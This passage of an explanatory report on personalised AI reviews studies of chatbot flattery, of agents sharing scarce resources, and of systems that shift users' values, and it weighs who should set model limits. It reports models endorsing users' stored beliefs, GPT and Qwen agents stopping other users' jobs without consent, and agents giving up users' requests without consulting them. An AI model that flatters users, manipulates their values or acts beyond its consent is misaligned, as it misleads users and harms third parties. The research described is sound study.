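|---|---|---|
| The user | Faster answers | The work of giving feedback |
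| The user | More useful answers | Dependence |
| The user | Respect for the user's values | Reinforcement of biases |
| The user | Autonomy | Profiling and stereotyping |
| The user | A sense of being understood | Treating the model as a person |
| The user | – | Loss of privacy |
| Society | Inclusion of neglected groups | Unequal access |
| Society | Representation of diverse views | Polarisation |
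| Society | Wider participation in design | Malicious use |
| Society | Productivity | Lost jobs |
| Society | – | Environmental costs |

The benefits and risks often have the same cause. If a model gives Ben better advice, he may also come to rely on it too much. Effects on single users can also add up. A model that confirms a user's prejudices leaves that user misinformed, and if it does this for millions of people, a society may split into camps.

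The researchers did not estimate how likely or serious each risk was. Personalised language models were new in 2024, so they based much of their argument on comparisons with social media and recommendation systems. Since then, other researchers have directly tested one of the risks, that models reinforce what users already think.

### Does personalisation make chatbots flatter their users?

A model can agree with a user without flattering them, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. They sent 14 models a set of 3,298 messages, each tailored to an invented user and designed to invite such agreement. Placing the user's profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement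 by 7 percentage points.

A stored conversation with a different user raised it too, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. So part of the effect seems to come from any personal conversation, even one that doesn't concern the user who is asking. Messages designed to elicit flattery can't show how often a model flatters people in ordinary use.

*PersistBench* (2026), a test of chatbots with long-term memory, found much higher failure rates, averaging 98.6% for questions about money and 96.1% for questions about identity. Most models endorsed the beliefs stored in their memory nearly every time, and switching the memory off substantially reduced the failures. *OP-Bench* (2026) has a separate category for flattery about values, with questions that exaggerate what a user cares about and invite the model to agree.

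Flattery can also affect people outside the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants got an AI's view of a conflict with another person. Those who got a flattering response were less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% when the chat was hypothetical and by 10% when it was live. The flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants still trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again. If they chose their own settings, many might choose the flattering version, even though it was worse for the other person.

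The comparison was with a less flattering AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with no AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI and found the longer-term effect in its title.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 people 10 tasks from a set of 30, which included investing money, dividing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the task with a chatbot, and everyone made a final decision.

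The chatbot was flattering, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. But participants with opposing leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to it than if they had decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the opposite. The likely reason for the smaller gap is that the chatbot's information outweighed its bias, since answers also became more accurate in tasks with a correct solution.

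A more flattering chatbot weakened the effect, but still didn't drive people further apart than no chat did. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, unlike those in the study of personal conflicts, who rated flattery higher. People may want approval more in a quarrel than in an investment task.

Conlon and Schwardmann's result is good evidence against the idea that any flattering chatbot must polarise its users. It is weaker evidence about personalisation, because it comes from short conversations on set tasks rather than from a chatbot with months of stored memories. Convergence also isn't always good. In a task such as dividing money with a stranger, people can differ because they have different values, and advice that moves everyone towards the same answer may erode those differences.

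### When everyone has their own agent

A system can also harm other people without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 drivers set off at the same time. The highway takes 60 minutes however many drivers use it. The city road takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it, so 30 minutes for 50 drivers and 60 for 100. If every route planner picks its own driver's fastest route, almost all of the drivers take the city road and spend about an hour on it. A single planner routing all the drivers could send half each way, which would cut the average to 45 minutes without making anyone's trip longer.

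That planner would have to decide who gets the quick road. It could base the decision on people's values, because drivers like Ben would rather take the highway and save fuel. Serving individuals is therefore compatible with coordinating a group, as long as someone coordinates it.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well language models do this. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where users share something scarce:

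- 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their changes merged into a shared program before a deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move other patients to fit them in.
- A group shares a food order or a booking, and one member has a special request.

In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The table shows the results for two of the five models. Results are percentages of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where they are the percentage of urgent patients seen on time without another patient losing out.

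| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator fulfilled the special request about twice as often as the separate agents. Without messages, agents sharing the computing budget reached only 7% and 2%. But when patients in the clinic gave all their information in one call, GPT-5.6-terra's separate agents did practically as well as its coordinator.

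The agents failed in different ways. As teams sharing a budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. With group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message reached it before it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of cases.

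These failures are mostly procedural, and procedural fixes worked. Stricter booking instructions raised the clinic results to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above their coordinators' results. In the computing-budget task, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value. When the researchers reran failed group orders and made agents read their messages before paying, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% when they reran the orders without that step.

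The experiment therefore doesn't show that people's values are too different for separate agents to serve. The coordinator also had the advantage of receiving everyone's requests in one place, which might not happen in practice. Real users may not want to share their medical details or budgets with a common agent, and whoever runs it gains power over all of them. The researchers set the value of each job themselves, so "best for the group" means best by their scale. Language models judged whether agents had consent or had made up claims, and nobody checked those judgements against people's. The scores in the table, however, came directly from the simulations' records.

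### When the system changes the values it measures

An AI system can change a user's values, though this report has so far treated those values as given and the system's task as finding and following them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, warns that the actions of AI agents may shape how human values develop, and it defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reported a temporary change of this kind in people's priorities after they talked to a language model.

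*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. The person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action can change both the situation and $\theta$, so the same action can be good by one reward function and bad by another.

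Their example is a man called Bob and an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, and seeing one is worth −100 to him. But seeing the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth +100. Suppose showing him nothing is worth 0, and the system acts five times. Whether it should show him the theories depends on whose judgement counts.

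| Whose judgement counts | Show them every time | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 | 0 |

The first row corresponds to maximising the sum of $R_{\theta_t}$, where $\theta_t$ is Bob's state at step $t$. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks do something like this, since each click reflects the user's current state. In any run of more than two steps, the system accepts a loss at the first step because the later gains outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the last row, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

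The middle row also has problems, though it looks safest. If the system had first measured Bob's preferences after he became a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one, even if he later began to doubt. Measuring again might not help, because someone whose values the system has kept from changing may report the same ones. A route planner could do the same on a small scale. If it offers Ana only fast roads because she once chose speed, all her later trips will seem to confirm that she wants speed.

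Following someone's original wishes can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served only his original ambition would keep him writing poetry even though he hated the life.

They compare eight objectives in all. One counts only the values the person would have developed without the system. Another looks only one step ahead, which removes slow manipulation but still allows clickbait. The most cautious accepts a policy $\pi$ only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could come to have:

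$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes, because he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives can either lead to unwanted influence or be too cautious to be useful.

They made these comparisons in very small examples and assumed that the system knows exactly how people change, which no real system does. That assumption makes their negative result stronger, since better measurement wouldn't remove the problem. The numbers don't show which influence is legitimate, because −100 and +100 could also describe someone who dreads therapy and is later glad of it. Someone has to judge whether the change came about in an acceptable way, and that requires more than a record of the person's preferences.

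### Who sets the limits

Kirk and colleagues propose limits in three layers, none of which can override the one above it. The law rules out some uses for everyone, such as inciting genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own rules for disputed cases, such as whether to allow a model with far-left or far-right views. Users decide the rest, such as the style and reading level of answers.

Developers' published rules have a similar structure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible, and separates top-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. The model should generally insult a user who asks to be roasted, despite a default against abuse, but it should not help a user make a bomb, whatever else the user says.

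Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants its chatbot to have, and the company uses it in training. A few "hard constraints" allow no exceptions, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic explains that firm rules are predictable and easy to test, but can work badly in situations that nobody foresaw.

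Ben's question about his sister is unlike the bomb or the roast. No list of rules could cover every family quarrel, so there is a good case for judgement here. But the chatbot then weighs his sister's interests the way its developer trained it to, and neither she nor Ben had a say in that training. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders object. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany calls Claude's constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency and points out that it even states that Anthropic's interests generally come before those of users.

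Companies could instead ask the public where the limits should be. The result depends heavily on who is asked and how, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they compared datasets of human preferences. Some of the conversations contained false or unjustified claims about morality or relationships. On a public website where people compare chatbots, voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often, by 23 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, which used representative samples, people preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2 points. The conversations and instructions also differed, so the samples may not fully explain the gap. Even so, a company that let its most active users set the rules could produce a more flattering chatbot than the wider public would choose.

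Tzeng and Dignum favour negotiation among the people affected. In their urban planning example, a planner presents a draft. Residents, developers and campaign groups explain what matters to them and bargain over changes, and the planner then revises the draft. Unlike a survey, negotiation lets people learn from one another and change their minds. The time it takes is reasonable when planning a new district, but too long for every message to a sister.

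Software agents could negotiate faster on people's behalf, but might concede too much. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a post about research at Anthropic, describes agents with conflicting instructions for one shared program. They agreed to hold a tournament, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. That may have been the best way to resolve the conflict, but the users might have wanted to be consulted first. Limits on how far an agent may concede, like those in Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method for forming agreements, would give users some protection, as long as the program checks them against each user's original position.

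Negotiation also leaves out people who aren't represented in it. The residents of a street that becomes a shortcut may have no planner of their own, and Ben's sister may never learn that he asked a chatbot about her. Protection for these people has to come from rules that the user can't switch off, or from a system that considers their interests without being asked.
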